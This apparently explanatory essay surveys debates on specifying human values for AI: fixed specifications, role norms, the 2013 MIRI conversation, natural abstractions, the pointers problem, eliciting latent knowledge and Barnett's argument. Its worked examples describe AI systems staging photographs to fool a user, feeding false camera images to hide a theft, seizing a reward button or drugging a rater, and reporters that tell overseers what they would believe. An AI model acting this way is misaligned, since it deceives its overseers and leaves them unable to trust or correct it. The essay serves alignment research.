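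Spizzirri concludes that a fixed specification is not enough to keep an AI aligned as it gains abilities and meets new situations. Spizzirri presented this as an impossibility in an earlier version of the paper, but concedes in the April 2026 version that some fixed solution nobody has thought of might work.

Hume's gap prevents a designer from deriving values from behaviour alone. It is less of a problem if the designer openly adds a normative assumption, such as that the AI ought to help people get what they would endorse on reflection. Behaviour is then evidence about what they would endorse, which is a factual question. Spizzirri objects that this only moves the gap into the assumption. That is true, but anyone who acts on an ethical belief relies on some assumption of this kind, and Spizzirri admits that the paper's alternative doesn't close the gap either.

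The second premise is plausible, but the conclusion seems too strong. An AI with several incomparable objectives still has to pick one action, and Spizzirri argues that it must then weight the objectives arbitrarily or no longer count as aligned. But if there is no correct weighting, an AI that picks one of two incomparable options has not got the weighting wrong. It can still rule out any option that is worse than another in every respect, and let the person decide between the rest. Spizzirri replies that asking people about every decision doesn't scale, so whether this approach is practical depends on how many decisions involve incomparable options.

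As for the third premise, a specification can refer to whatever people would count as consent once they understood the new situation, and an AI can keep learning what that is. Spizzirri answers that even an AI retrained every hour pursues a fixed target between updates. But whether an hour-old target is dangerous depends on how quickly the AI is changing the world, not just on whether the target is fixed. Spizzirri's alternative is an AI whose values develop continuously through its dealings with people. Spizzirri acknowledges that such values might drift away from human ones or be manipulated, and that checking them would be at least as hard.

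Spizzirri also cites experiments in which models that behaved well in ordinary chats pursued harmful goals when they had tools and could act on their own. These experiments are good evidence that behaviour in training may not carry over to new conditions, but weaker evidence for the argument about values, because a model that had imperfectly learned a good specification could behave the same way.

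### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share many of these doubts and suggest a more modest target. They think an AI should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. On their view, RLHF already works partly like this. Raters who mark one answer as more truthful than another are applying a standard, not reporting which answer they would enjoy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this reading and adds that the ratings stay fixed while users and the world change.

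Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't presume to know what someone wants, puts a person's deeper values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and refuses to harm others. When someone faces a hard choice, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. Such an assistant wouldn't need to know the exact difference in value between salad and cake for Alice. It could ask her in the morning whether she wants a reminder of her resolution at lunchtime, and then do as she said.

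The approach also handles disagreement differently. If answers A and B affect only the person who reads them, the 60 people and the 40 can each have their own assistant, without anyone combining their rankings. If an AI affects others, people can negotiate limits on what it may do, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect to be much easier than agreeing on a scale for ranking every outcome. These limits need not follow the majority. For example, even if most users enjoyed a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, a fair agreement could still give copyright holders a veto.

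People may fail to agree even on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI could then follow the norms people would have agreed to, but working out those norms involves some of the same choices as extrapolating people's volition, such as who takes part and how well informed they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also do not settle what makes a bargain fair between parties of unequal power. Agreed norms can also conflict in cases nobody foresaw, as OpenAI's did over the great-grandmother's story.

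So the AI would still have much to infer, but about something narrower than everything a person values. People can read a public standard, argue about how it applies and correct an AI that misreads it. They can't do this with a reward function that exists only as a latent variable. Public standards work best for roles people already understand. An AI that allocates a health service's budget would still have to weigh some lives against others, and the people negotiating its norms would themselves have to deal with Arrhenius's four principles.

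## Would a perfect predictor of people contain a concept of what they value?

Whether designers aim at a person's values or the norms of a role, their job would be much easier if an AI that predicted people well already had a concept of that target. A concept here means a distinct part of the AI's model that someone could identify. An AI that predicts Alice perfectly must use information about her values, because they affect what she does. But that information might be spread throughout the model, as a speaker's accent is spread throughout a sound recording, with no distinct part that represents her values.

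### The conversation of October 2013

Five people argued about this question on 27 October 2013. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI safe. Their visitors were Steinhardt, then a graduate student; Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and later a co-founder of Anthropic; and Holden Karnofsky, who was running the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is an edited transcript of the discussion. MIRI (2014) also published a summary of the disagreements, which Steinhardt drafted. Yudkowsky thought the draft expressed several of his views poorly and wrote his own versions.

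They came to the question through an argument about testing. Yudkowsky accepted that after 1,000 successful draws from a barrel, the next draw from the same barrel had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. But an AI that becomes far more capable is no longer drawing from the same barrel. Yudkowsky returned to the AI that manufactures smiley faces, which might have made people happy 10,000 times before it could manufacture the faces.

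Steinhardt and Amodei found it implausible that an AI could become powerful without being able to tell happiness from a smiling face. They argued that such an AI would have a very brittle model of the world and, because the world changes all the time, would break down long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have understood the difference all along, and that the programmers would have misunderstood what it was trying to do. He wasn't worried that a superintelligence would have an inaccurate model of the world. From then on, the argument was about whether an AI with an accurate model would also have the right values.

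### Why nothing corrects a wrong value

Yudkowsky's main argument was that "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong values. If a fault makes an AI believe that dropped objects usually rise, Bayesian updating will correct that belief after a few have fallen.

Suppose the AI is meant to value Alice's health and her rest, but a fault reverses the sign on rest. The AI predicts that a noisy night will raise its score by one unit. It makes the noise, Alice lies awake, and the score rises as predicted. Its predictions were all correct, so it has no error to learn from. In Yudkowsky's version, a fault changes 10% of the AI's utility function, and nothing in the other 90% can detect the change.

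Amodei suggested that safety and competence might still go together, since many dangerous designs would fail for ordinary reasons first. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but he saw no reason why competence would guarantee safety.

Steinhardt's better reply was that designers could give the AI an indirect objective, such as bringing about whatever Alice values. A mistake about rest is then a false belief about Alice, which observation can correct, as when the AI predicts that she will avoid naps and she takes one. Yudkowsky accepted that a "meta-utility function", a rule for working out the objective from facts about the world, would let Bayesian updating correct the AI's values. But designers would have to build that rule in deliberately, and no observation would correct it. He guessed that getting the rule right was 10% of the work and that making sure it survived as the AI modified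 itself was the other 90%.

With an indirect objective, the AI can discover any error about Alice except one that leaves all its predictions unchanged. Mindermann and Armstrong later showed that such errors are unavoidable without further assumptions.

### Forming the right concept

An AI can't learn that someone values something it has no way to represent. Steinhardt described systems that inferred a driver's goals by choosing from a family of utility functions, with one setting for smooth road, another for slippery road and so on. Yudkowsky asked whether the system had formed the concept of slipperiness by itself. It hadn't, because people had labelled the roads in advance. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt saw no big difference between learning from such a family and learning an arbitrary utility function. Yudkowsky thought it would be extremely hard to write a family that included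 what people consider right, or even their selfish desires, unless it could express any computable function.

Yudkowsky proposed a test in which an AI that has never heard of video games watches someone play *Super Mario Bros.* The player jumps on one creature, dodges another and eats a mushroom. To learn what the player wants, the AI has to form the concept of survival and notice that all these actions lead to it. Steinhardt thought this was an ordinary problem of learning about the world, and that an AI unable to form new concepts would be useless anyway.

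Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could form any concept, but he distinguished between natural and unnatural categories. An AI forms a natural category because it helps with prediction. After seeing three members, it can guess what a fourth will be like. His example of an unnatural category was whether Terri Schiavo was a person. She was an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. People draw the line between person and non-person because of what they care about, but once an AI knows the state of Schiavo's brain, calling her a person or not adds nothing to its predictions about her.

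Steinhardt, Amodei and Karnofsky thought that this category was natural too. Steinhardt argued that an AI would need it to predict other people. Whether someone thinks of Schiavo as a person affects how they vote, what they say to her family and whether they join a protest. That seems right, but such an AI would need several versions of the category, since people draw the line in different places. It wouldn't need to decide which version is correct to predict what each person will do.

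### Approval and the reasons for it

Yudkowsky expected an AI that predicted people to have a category for whatever they would agree to, but this category would include every way of fooling them. For example, people respond to how an option is worded, so an AI that ignored the wording would make bad predictions about what they would approve.

Steinhardt answered that an AI would predict better by separating the reasons people agree. Someone may agree after thinking a proposal through, because of an emotional appeal, or because a machine has interfered with their brain. Suppose ten influences, each present or absent, raise or lower the chance that someone agrees. A model that treats the person as a black box has to learn a separate number for each of the 1,024 combinations. A model that separates the influences needs only 11, one for each influence and one for the chance of agreement when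 none is present, so it learns from far fewer examples and can make predictions for combinations it has never seen.

Steinhardt concluded that the AI would have a concept of what he called his "actual desires", though it might be one of a thousand concepts, with nothing to mark it as special and no connection to what the AI does. Yudkowsky accepted that the different reasons for agreeing were natural categories, though he expected a very intelligent AI to model people at a lower level. He did not agree that one of the categories would be what people want.

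Yudkowsky's counterexample was prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. An AI that wants only to make paperclips has to know about this bias to manipulate people, but it has no reason to ask what their utility functions would look like without the bias. Yudkowsky considered that one of the most elementary questions about what people want.

Suppose Alice counts losses double, and someone offers her a coin toss that wins her $110 or loses her $100. The bet is worth this much to her:

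0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −45

She refuses the bet. If she weighted losses and gains equally, it would be worth +5 and she would accept. The AI needs only the first number to predict her refusal.

Steinhardt's argument extends to this case. Suppose the AI has to predict how Alice would react to 100 outcomes, each of which someone might describe as a gain or as a loss. It could store 200 separate numbers, or 100 values and one loss weight of 2. The second model is about half the size, so a good predictor would probably find it, and could then easily work out what Alice would choose if the weight were 1.

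But predicting Alice's choice doesn't establish whether it is what she wants. The weight of 2 may be a bias, in which case a friend should talk her into the bet. Or losing $100 may really hurt her twice as much as winning $100 pleases her, in which case the friend should leave her alone. Both accounts use the same 101 numbers and predict the same refusal. Steinhardt's argument makes it likely that a predictor would contain the parts from which someone could assemble an account of Alice's values, but it doesn't show that any of those parts would be correctly labeled.

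### Fulfilment and addiction

Karnofsky asked whether there was really no natural difference between what makes people say "yay" and what a reasonable person would call flourishing. Amodei thought there was one, because the brain of someone addicted to crack cocaine must be doing something very different from the brain of someone living a fulfilled life.

Yudkowsky accepted that two such people would differ in many natural ways. One is addicted and the other isn't, their dopamine systems behave differently, and one may be guided by a philosophy they can put into words. But dividing all of humanity into fulfilled and unfulfilled lives requires a further distinction, and an AI that understood each person well enough would predict their behaviour without drawing that distinction. He also thought the natural category closest to fulfilment would include someone made to feel good by a machine stimulating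 their brain.

Amodei conceded this for any category based on a short stretch of brain activity, but he meant one that covered a longer period and more of a person's surroundings. Yudkowsky asked why an AI would need such a category to manipulate anyone. Amodei said that an AI that won quickly might not, but one that dealt with people for a long time might. Yudkowsky asked why again, and Steinhardt moved the conversation on before Amodei answered.

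A perfect predictor might need such a concept because people act on regret. A contented person and someone high on a drug may both say one evening that they feel wonderful. Over ten years, the drug user is more likely to try to quit, fall out with relatives and warn others against the drug. An AI that has to forecast all this needs something like a concept of what a person will regret, and its forecasts will be wrong if it gets that concept wrong. Such a concept comes much closer to what people value than momentary approval does. But an AI with enough influence could prevent the regret by keeping people too busy or too comfortable to reflect, and it could then predict them perfectly well without knowing what they would have regretted.

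### Should the question wait for a working AI?

Karnofsky objected that the others were discussing how to write down a utility function, hand it to an AI and let it run, whereas he expected a long period of testing and discovery first. He agreed that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems, but he thought a laboratory where researchers could "poke your AI" was a better place to do it than pure theory.

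Amodei listed three ways an AI might come to act on human values: designers could write a correct meta-utility function, the AI could keep explaining its plans and asking people for feedback, or its design could develop so gradually that it never moved far from human values. Yudkowsky was very sceptical of the third. He compared the feedback approach to building a machine that proves theorems with human help before anyone knows how to build one even with unlimited computing power. He wanted to know what the ideal solution looked like before approximating it.

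Yudkowsky also doubted that people would understand what the AI told them. Suppose they ask it for a way to cure malaria, and its design for a protein factory contains a smaller AI, which it labels as an efficiency component. Amodei replied that the difference between a protein factory and an AI is surely a natural one, and that the AI's own forecasts of what each would do should reveal it. Yudkowsky agreed that people could examine the forecasts and would catch things they considered errors but the AI did not. He was less hopeful that they would understand the AI's internal concepts. Someone might pick one of its millions of goals at random and find that it took five pages to translate into English, because every term needed explaining first. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov without using anything like Kasparov's reasoning.

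Yudkowsky said that if the problem turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems were easier to see inside. Amodei called this the linchpin of the whole debate. Karnofsky's approach has the most to offer here, because researchers can look inside a working system for a concept of what people value.

### Natural abstractions

The strongest case that a perfect predictor would contain the concept comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on formalising abstraction (Filan, 2022, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*). Wentworth observes that most details of an object have no noticeable effect at a distance. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no difference to someone across the road, because the random motion of the air wipes out their effects. The tree's height still matters, since it determines where the shadow falls.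 A natural abstraction is a summary that keeps the information relevant far away and drops the rest.

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different kinds of mind will arrive at the same summaries, because the summaries depend mainly on how the world works. Wentworth's evidence was that neural networks with different designs and training data often represent "tree" as the activity of one artificial neuron or a combination of a few, though nobody designed them to. The networks have too little capacity to represent every leaf, so they must use a summary.

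He thought human values might be similar, because "human" is a natural abstraction for the same reasons as "tree", and people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He put the chance that systems trained to predict would have a simple representation of human values at about 70%. He later became more confident, at 85% or above, that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less sure about values themselves. *The AI is the model* makes a similar point about the things people care about. An AI that models a person also has to model the world as that person sees it, so it needs a concept of the gym if the gym comes up in the person's plans. A list of everything that comes up in the person's plans would be useful, but it wouldn't give the value they place on each item.

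Wentworth also described how an AI might pick up the concept without anyone designing it to. Developers train a model to predict the world, and then train it further on human ratings. If the model already has a simple representation of what people value, using that representation may be the easiest way to match the ratings. He gave this a 10–20% chance of working if the representation existed, and about 10% overall.

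The low number comes from a difficulty that Bayes' rule makes precise. Suppose raters approve what people value 95% of the time, and the other 5% are mistakes that follow a pattern, such as preferring confident answers. One hypothesis is that the ratings track what people value, with 5% random noise. The other is that they track what raters approve, mistakes included, which predicts every rating correctly. If describing the raters' habits takes 20 extra bits, a simplicity prior favours "what people value" by about a million to one. But each rating shifts the odds towards "what raters approve" by an average of

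0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

After about 70 ratings, the advantage is gone. Even if the raters' habits took 1,000 extra bits to describe, 3,500 ratings would erase it. The plan works only if the data are good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal the pattern in the mistakes, and Wentworth acknowledged that such data might not exist. If the mistakes had no pattern, approval would predict the ratings no better than values would, and the problem would disappear.

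### Objections to natural abstraction

Critics of Wentworth's argument pointed out that a good predictor would have many concepts close to human values. It would represent what people say they value, probably with a separate version for each social group, as well as how often people smile and how much money they have. Anyone searching for the concept of human values with data based on what people say would most likely find one of the concepts of stated values instead. Steinhardt's list of a thousand concepts presents the same problem, but here the wrong concepts also fit the available evidence better than the right one.

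Another critic predicted that two networks trained on different data would agree about ordinary trees but disagree about logs, saplings and plastic Christmas trees. A concept can be natural for typical cases but vague for unusual ones. This vagueness doesn't matter in most conversations about trees, but it is more worrying in an AI's objective, because strong optimisation tends to lead to unusual cases.

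In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects an AI's concepts to be fundamentally alien, at least where it matters. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find a recognisable concept of electrons inside an AI, but that he expected larger differences for concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One example is "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying. He thought human values also depended heavily on the mind that holds them.

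In a published conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky suggests why people find such concepts easy. Alexander asks why most children who are punished for stealing learn "don't steal", when "don't get caught stealing" fits the punishments just as well. Yudkowsky attributes this largely to what evolution built into human brains. One of his examples is that people predict others by using their own brains to imitate them. Someone who sees a rock land on another person's foot winces. A person who wants to know what a friend would like can imagine being the friend and notice how it feels. An AI with a different kind of mind would have to model the friend without using its own mind as a stand-in.

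But an AI that builds its model from the outside still has a model. Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do, but thought it might well represent the concept to predict them. Others made the same argument about values. They argued that people constantly try to explain what they would want if they were more consistent, and that an AI that knew what they meant could more easily predict what they say next. One of them compared this to predicting students' mistakes in a mathematics exam, which is much easier for someone who knows the right answers.

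The comparison is a good reply to Yudkowsky's claim that a predictor has no reason to separate wants from biases. It works best where people are trying to reach a right answer, as when Alice wants the quickest way home and takes a wrong turn. It is unclear whether the coin toss has a right answer.

### Evidence from systems that predict people

In 2013, Yudkowsky wrongly expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden jump in ability. Language models learn mainly by predicting what people write, and they can explain both sides of the Schiavo case in detail. Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Steinhardt was right that predicting people would lead AI systems to form such categories. The correlation is weaker evidence about values, because a model could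 score that well by knowing what people tend to say, and averages hide disagreement.

Centaur is a more direct attempt to predict behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2025, further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in nearly all of the experiments, and it still predicted well when the researchers changed the story used to present a task.

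Critics led by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that Centaur doesn't share the limits that produce human behaviour. In a test of short-term memory, it could recall 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. Accurate predictions within a set of experiments therefore don't show that a model contains the causes of the behaviour. Centaur's training also didn't require it to separate those causes into wants and mistakes, because it was scored only on whether it predicted the choice. It may have learned to separate them anyway, but we can't determine that from its accuracy.

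Looking inside a model gives better evidence, but the results so far suggest that a concept can be hard to find even if the model has it. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a method meant to find a language model's representation of what is true without labelled answers. When they added a fictional character's opinion to each question, the method tended to find that opinion instead. The researchers could detect the mistake because they knew the true answers. Someone trying to distinguish a model's representation of what is good from its representations of what people approve of or say they want would have no such answers to check against.

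### If prediction were perfect

Most arguments that an AI would form a concept of human values assume it has limited resources. Modeling ten yes-or-no influences separately saves effort when examples are scarce, but with unlimited data, a table of all 1,024 combinations predicts just as well. Similarly, Wentworth argues that an AI that could simulate every molecule in a forest could predict everything about the trees without needing the concept of a tree. An ideal predictor of people might likewise have less of a concept of their values than a mediocre one.

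A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't clearly ensure that a perfect predictor would contain a concept of what people value. It favours short programs, however long they take to run, and the shortest program that predicts human behaviour exactly might simulate brains cell by cell. That program would make the same predictions as a perfect predictor that models people's wishes, so no test of their predictions could show which one contained the concept.

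Designers with a perfect simulation could ask it what Alice would say about a plan after ten years of well-informed reflection in which nobody manipulated her. But they would have to specify what counts as manipulation, and Yudkowsky thought manipulation was another unnatural category. Muehlhauser added that defining it would take something like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Amodei suggested a simpler test of checking whether the AI's plans take account of how people will react to what it tells them. This test doesn't depend on anyone's values because it concerns a fact about the AI's reasoning. But it would also count good teaching as manipulation, since a good teacher chooses an explanation because the student will understand it.

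Near the end of the conversation in Open Philanthropy's transcript, Steinhardt proposed studying an ideal case in which an AI with unlimited computing power has to learn another agent's utility function, which takes perhaps a billion bits to write down. The quantity of information is not a serious obstacle, because a billion yes-or-no answers could supply it, and an agent answering one question per second would finish in about 32 years. But the AI would still have to know how the agent's answers depend on the agent's utility function. Steinhardt's case does at least assume that the agent has one.

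In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, an AI with infinite computing power has to learn its utility function from the brains of a whole species without gaining any incentive to rewrite them. An AI that serves whatever it finds in people's brains could have such an incentive, because editing them to want less would make its job easier. Yudkowsky suspected this version was too easy, but thought it worth publishing because his own solution might be wrong or nobody else might find one.

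## Can an AI be made to pursue values it already understands?

Suppose an AI's model of the world contains a concept of what Alice values. It will also contain concepts of what she says, what she rates highly and what would stop her complaining, and so far none of them influences what the AI does. If the model holds a million concepts, designers need only 20 yes-or-no answers to pick one out, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Writing down Alice's values from scratch would take far more information. But the 20 answers have to distinguish the right concept from similar ones, and designers can only give answers they know.

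### Values that refer to things people never observe

Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), argues that the hard part of learning someone's values is working out what the values refer to. He imagines a person with no biases, who always takes the action with the highest expected utility. The inputs to that utility function are mostly latent variables in the person's model of the world. People care about how trees and other people really are, which they infer from what they see. Someone who pays to have a name engraved on a departing spacecraft wants it to be there, even though they would never find out if the engraver forgot.

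An AI that learns from people's judgments may learn to satisfy those judgments rather than the values behind them. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide is under way in some of these worlds, but hardly any of the pictures show it. The person gives low rankings only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so the AI learns that genocides should stay out of the news.

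A small calculation shows how an AI could exploit the gap. Suppose Alice pays for a well in a village she will never visit. A working well is worth 10 units to her, and a broken one is worth nothing. She will see one photograph of the well. Running water makes her 95% confident that the well works, and a dry pump convinces her that it doesn't.

| The AI's plan | Alice's average estimate afterwards | Real expected value |
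|---|---|---|
| Repair the pump, with a 90% chance of success | 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 | 9 |
| Leave the pump broken and stage the photograph | 9.5 | 0 |

An AI that maximises Alice's estimate will stage the photograph. To do what she wants, it has to find the part of its own model that corresponds to her idea of a well that works. The AI may model the well as valves, pressures and groundwater that Alice has never thought about, and someone or something has to connect those details to her distinction between working and broken.

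Some of the things people value have no counterpart in an accurate model of the world. Suppose Alice leaves out food for her grandmother's ghost. She wants the ghost to be content, and it isn't enough for her to believe that it is. An AI that adopts Alice's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model contains no ghost for it to please. Steinhardt had warned that designers might use a wrong model of a person. Wentworth considers the problem of the ghost more severe, because the wrong model is the person's own and designers can't replace it.

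A reviewer of Wentworth's essay proposed a partial solution. People learn, so a person's model of the world is less like a fixed theory than like a prior, a loose basic picture that many detailed hypotheses could fill in. Let ι (the Greek letter iota) be a rule that turns each detailed state s into a state of the basic picture, and let r be the reward the person attaches to states of that picture. The value of the detailed state is then

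r(ι(s))

Alice can learn all about groundwater without losing track of what she wanted, as long as every new state still counts as "working" or "broken". That condition seems adequate for wells. The ghost remains a problem unless Alice's basic picture of the world is general enough not to require ghosts. The AI also has to find ι, and Alice can't write it down for states she has never imagined.

Alice's choices won't reveal her whole utility function either. Suppose her utility is a sum, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + …, with one term for each person whose happiness she cares about. If a decision affects only X₃, she needs to consider only f₃. Her behaviour therefore carries no information about how much she values the happiness of people she never affects. An AI that acts on a larger scale than Alice would affect many of those people, and would need the missing terms.

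### The guarded diamond

In the well example, the AI could predict that the photograph would mislead Alice. It would help if someone could ask the AI whether the well worked and get a true answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how one might train an AI to give such answers.

In the scenario, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A trained predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. A search then looks for actions whose forecast footage people would like. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the footage alone. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can look just as good as one that stops a thief.

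To forecast what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so in that sense it already has the information people need. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. Designers would train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully in other cases.

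Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's account of what is happening into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every position in space, the translator answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" by looking up where the diamond is and reporting whether that position is inside the vault. A human simulator answers the same question by working out what a person would conclude from the actions and the forecast footage alone.

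| What happens | What a careful viewer concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a picture over the lens and takes it | It is gone | No | No |
| The AI's own plan removes it and feeds the camera false images | It is there | No | Yes |

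People can label the first three cases reliably, but the two reporters agree on all of them, so more of these labels don't change the odds between the reporters. The same was true of the two hypotheses about smiling faces. The reporters disagree only on the fourth case, where the viewer's label would be wrong, so including such cases makes matters worse. If each reporter's answer has a 99% chance of matching the label, every label from a deceived viewer multiplies the odds in favour of the human simulator by 99, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 10²⁰.

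### Attempts to separate the two reporters

The obvious remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. Christiano and colleagues work through several ways to do this, and for each one they look for a new reporter that would pass the improved training and still mislead people.

A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A viewer who checks only three others will miss it, so a reporter that imitates this viewer gets the label wrong. A reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all 100 gets it right, but it would still mislabel an attack based on physics that no human understands.

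AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but even if the assistants were honest, explaining might take far more resources than predicting. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold would plausibly take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain to a biologist why a particular protein folds as it does. With limited resources, people would then understand less than the predictor had learned, and the reporter could imitate what the best-informed people believe.

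Finally, people might skip the explanations and adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. But that model may have no part that stands for "diamond" or "thief", in which case the people using it couldn't tell whether the diamond was safe. The pointers problem arises here too, even though a diamond is an ordinary object.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data would not be enough, and that designers also need a reason for training to produce the translator rather than the simulator when both fit the data. A preference for simplicity might provide one, but only if translating takes a shorter program than simulating a person. If people often appear in the footage, the predictor probably already has a good model of people, and the simulator could shorten its program by reusing that model.

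Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples show only that the methods aren't guaranteed to work. Ordinary training might not produce a human simulator. They grant that direct translation might be the most natural thing for a reporter to learn, since the predictor has already worked out most of what the reporter needs. The scenario is also easier than value specification in one respect, because everyone agrees on what it means for a diamond to be in a room. Christiano and colleagues think that truthful answers to such plain questions may be enough to define an acceptable objective even for a very powerful AI. If so, designers could leave questions such as whether Alice is flourishing to people who have accurate information.

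### Did language models solve part of the problem?

The question is no longer only a thought experiment, because anyone can ask a language model whether a plan is good and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this ability solves much of a problem that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI, had expected to be hard.

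Barnett's argument depends on separating three achievements: an AI understanding human values somewhere in its model, people having an explicit function they can consult to learn how good an outcome is, and an AI trying to bring about the outcomes that function rates highly. He agrees that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He thinks GPT-4 was on course to provide the second, a function "about as good as humans" at telling good outcomes from bad, and that MIRI used to regard getting such a function as a serious obstacle.

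The older texts bear on both sides of the dispute:

- In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that "extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". The abstract of the same paper warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".
- MIRI's 2017 technical agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the operators' full intentions in a form a machine can read. MIRI added there that understanding the goals isn't sufficient, and that "the system must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them".
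- In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He said that "the critical work is mostly in designing an effective value learning process", and in connecting the part of the AI that chooses actions to the resulting objective.
- A page on Arbital, a site for explaining ideas in AI alignment, describes a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its value. Having one, according to the page, "probably solves the whole problem".

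On this evidence, MIRI expected it to be hard both to obtain the function and to get an AI to pursue it. Barnett is right that the first difficulty was part of MIRI's case, and Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. But MIRI had written about pursuit all along, so it did not invent that concern after language models arrived.

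In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it makes an already unreliable process harder. If designers don't know how to put even a single chosen bit into an AI's preferences, they are much less likely to succeed with a complex target. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, because both improve a part that was never the obstacle.

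Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking that understanding was hard. He argued that if people have a working function, an AI only has to care about whatever that function returns, which is easy to specify. One participant summed up his position as a very short program that queries GPT about what is good.

Another participant objected that a program could just as well dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Defenders of Barnett's view replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside an AI could share the AI's knowledge of the situation. This answers the point about context but doesn't establish that the AI would be motivated to act on the language model's output.

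Another argument in the discussion is that easy access to a concept may not help much. Training tends to produce the simplest objective that fits, so the result depends on how hard human values are to specify compared with rival objectives. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify what people value and 990 to specify what people rate highly. In a better model of the world, those numbers might fall to 30 and 20. Human values would then be far easier to specify, but a simplicity prior would still favour what people rate highly by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1.

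Soares questioned whether the function was good enough. A model may know that someone should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but he thought the hard part of value specification is finding concepts that remain worth pursuing when a very capable AI optimises for them. He thought ordinary people can't state such concepts either, so matching their answers to moral dilemmas is not enough. Barnett asked for a specific task that people can do but models would still fail at by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text written before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do, though he conceded that this would test the relevant ability only indirectly. He did not expect near-future models to devise something like coherent extrapolated volition by themselves.

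Barnett and his critics partly disagree because they mean different things by "human values". Language models can report well what people say they value when asked, but a model that answers like an ordinary person is at most a starting point if the target is what people would conclude after much longer and better-informed reflection. Barnett considers that higher standard unfair, because *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the target as the judgments that "you would make". That is a good reply about what the older essay required, but it leaves open whether a function that reproduces those judgments would stay accurate when an AI searches hard for outcomes the function overrates, as happens with over-optimised reward models.

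When the argument resumed in 2024, Yudkowsky raised this difficulty again, arguing that any function has to run on something physical. If it runs on a person pressing a button, a capable AI may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button raises the score. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, because judging a result is usually easier than producing it and because people can use other AI tools to help them judge. Looking back on his essay, he also restated his main point without the history, saying that many people had expected an AI to follow its instructions to a literal and disastrous extreme, but language models mostly do what the user meant.

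### Models that know better

Researchers can test whether a model acts on what it understands. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that good behaviour generalises, as it would in a person. Some later models are clear counterexamples.

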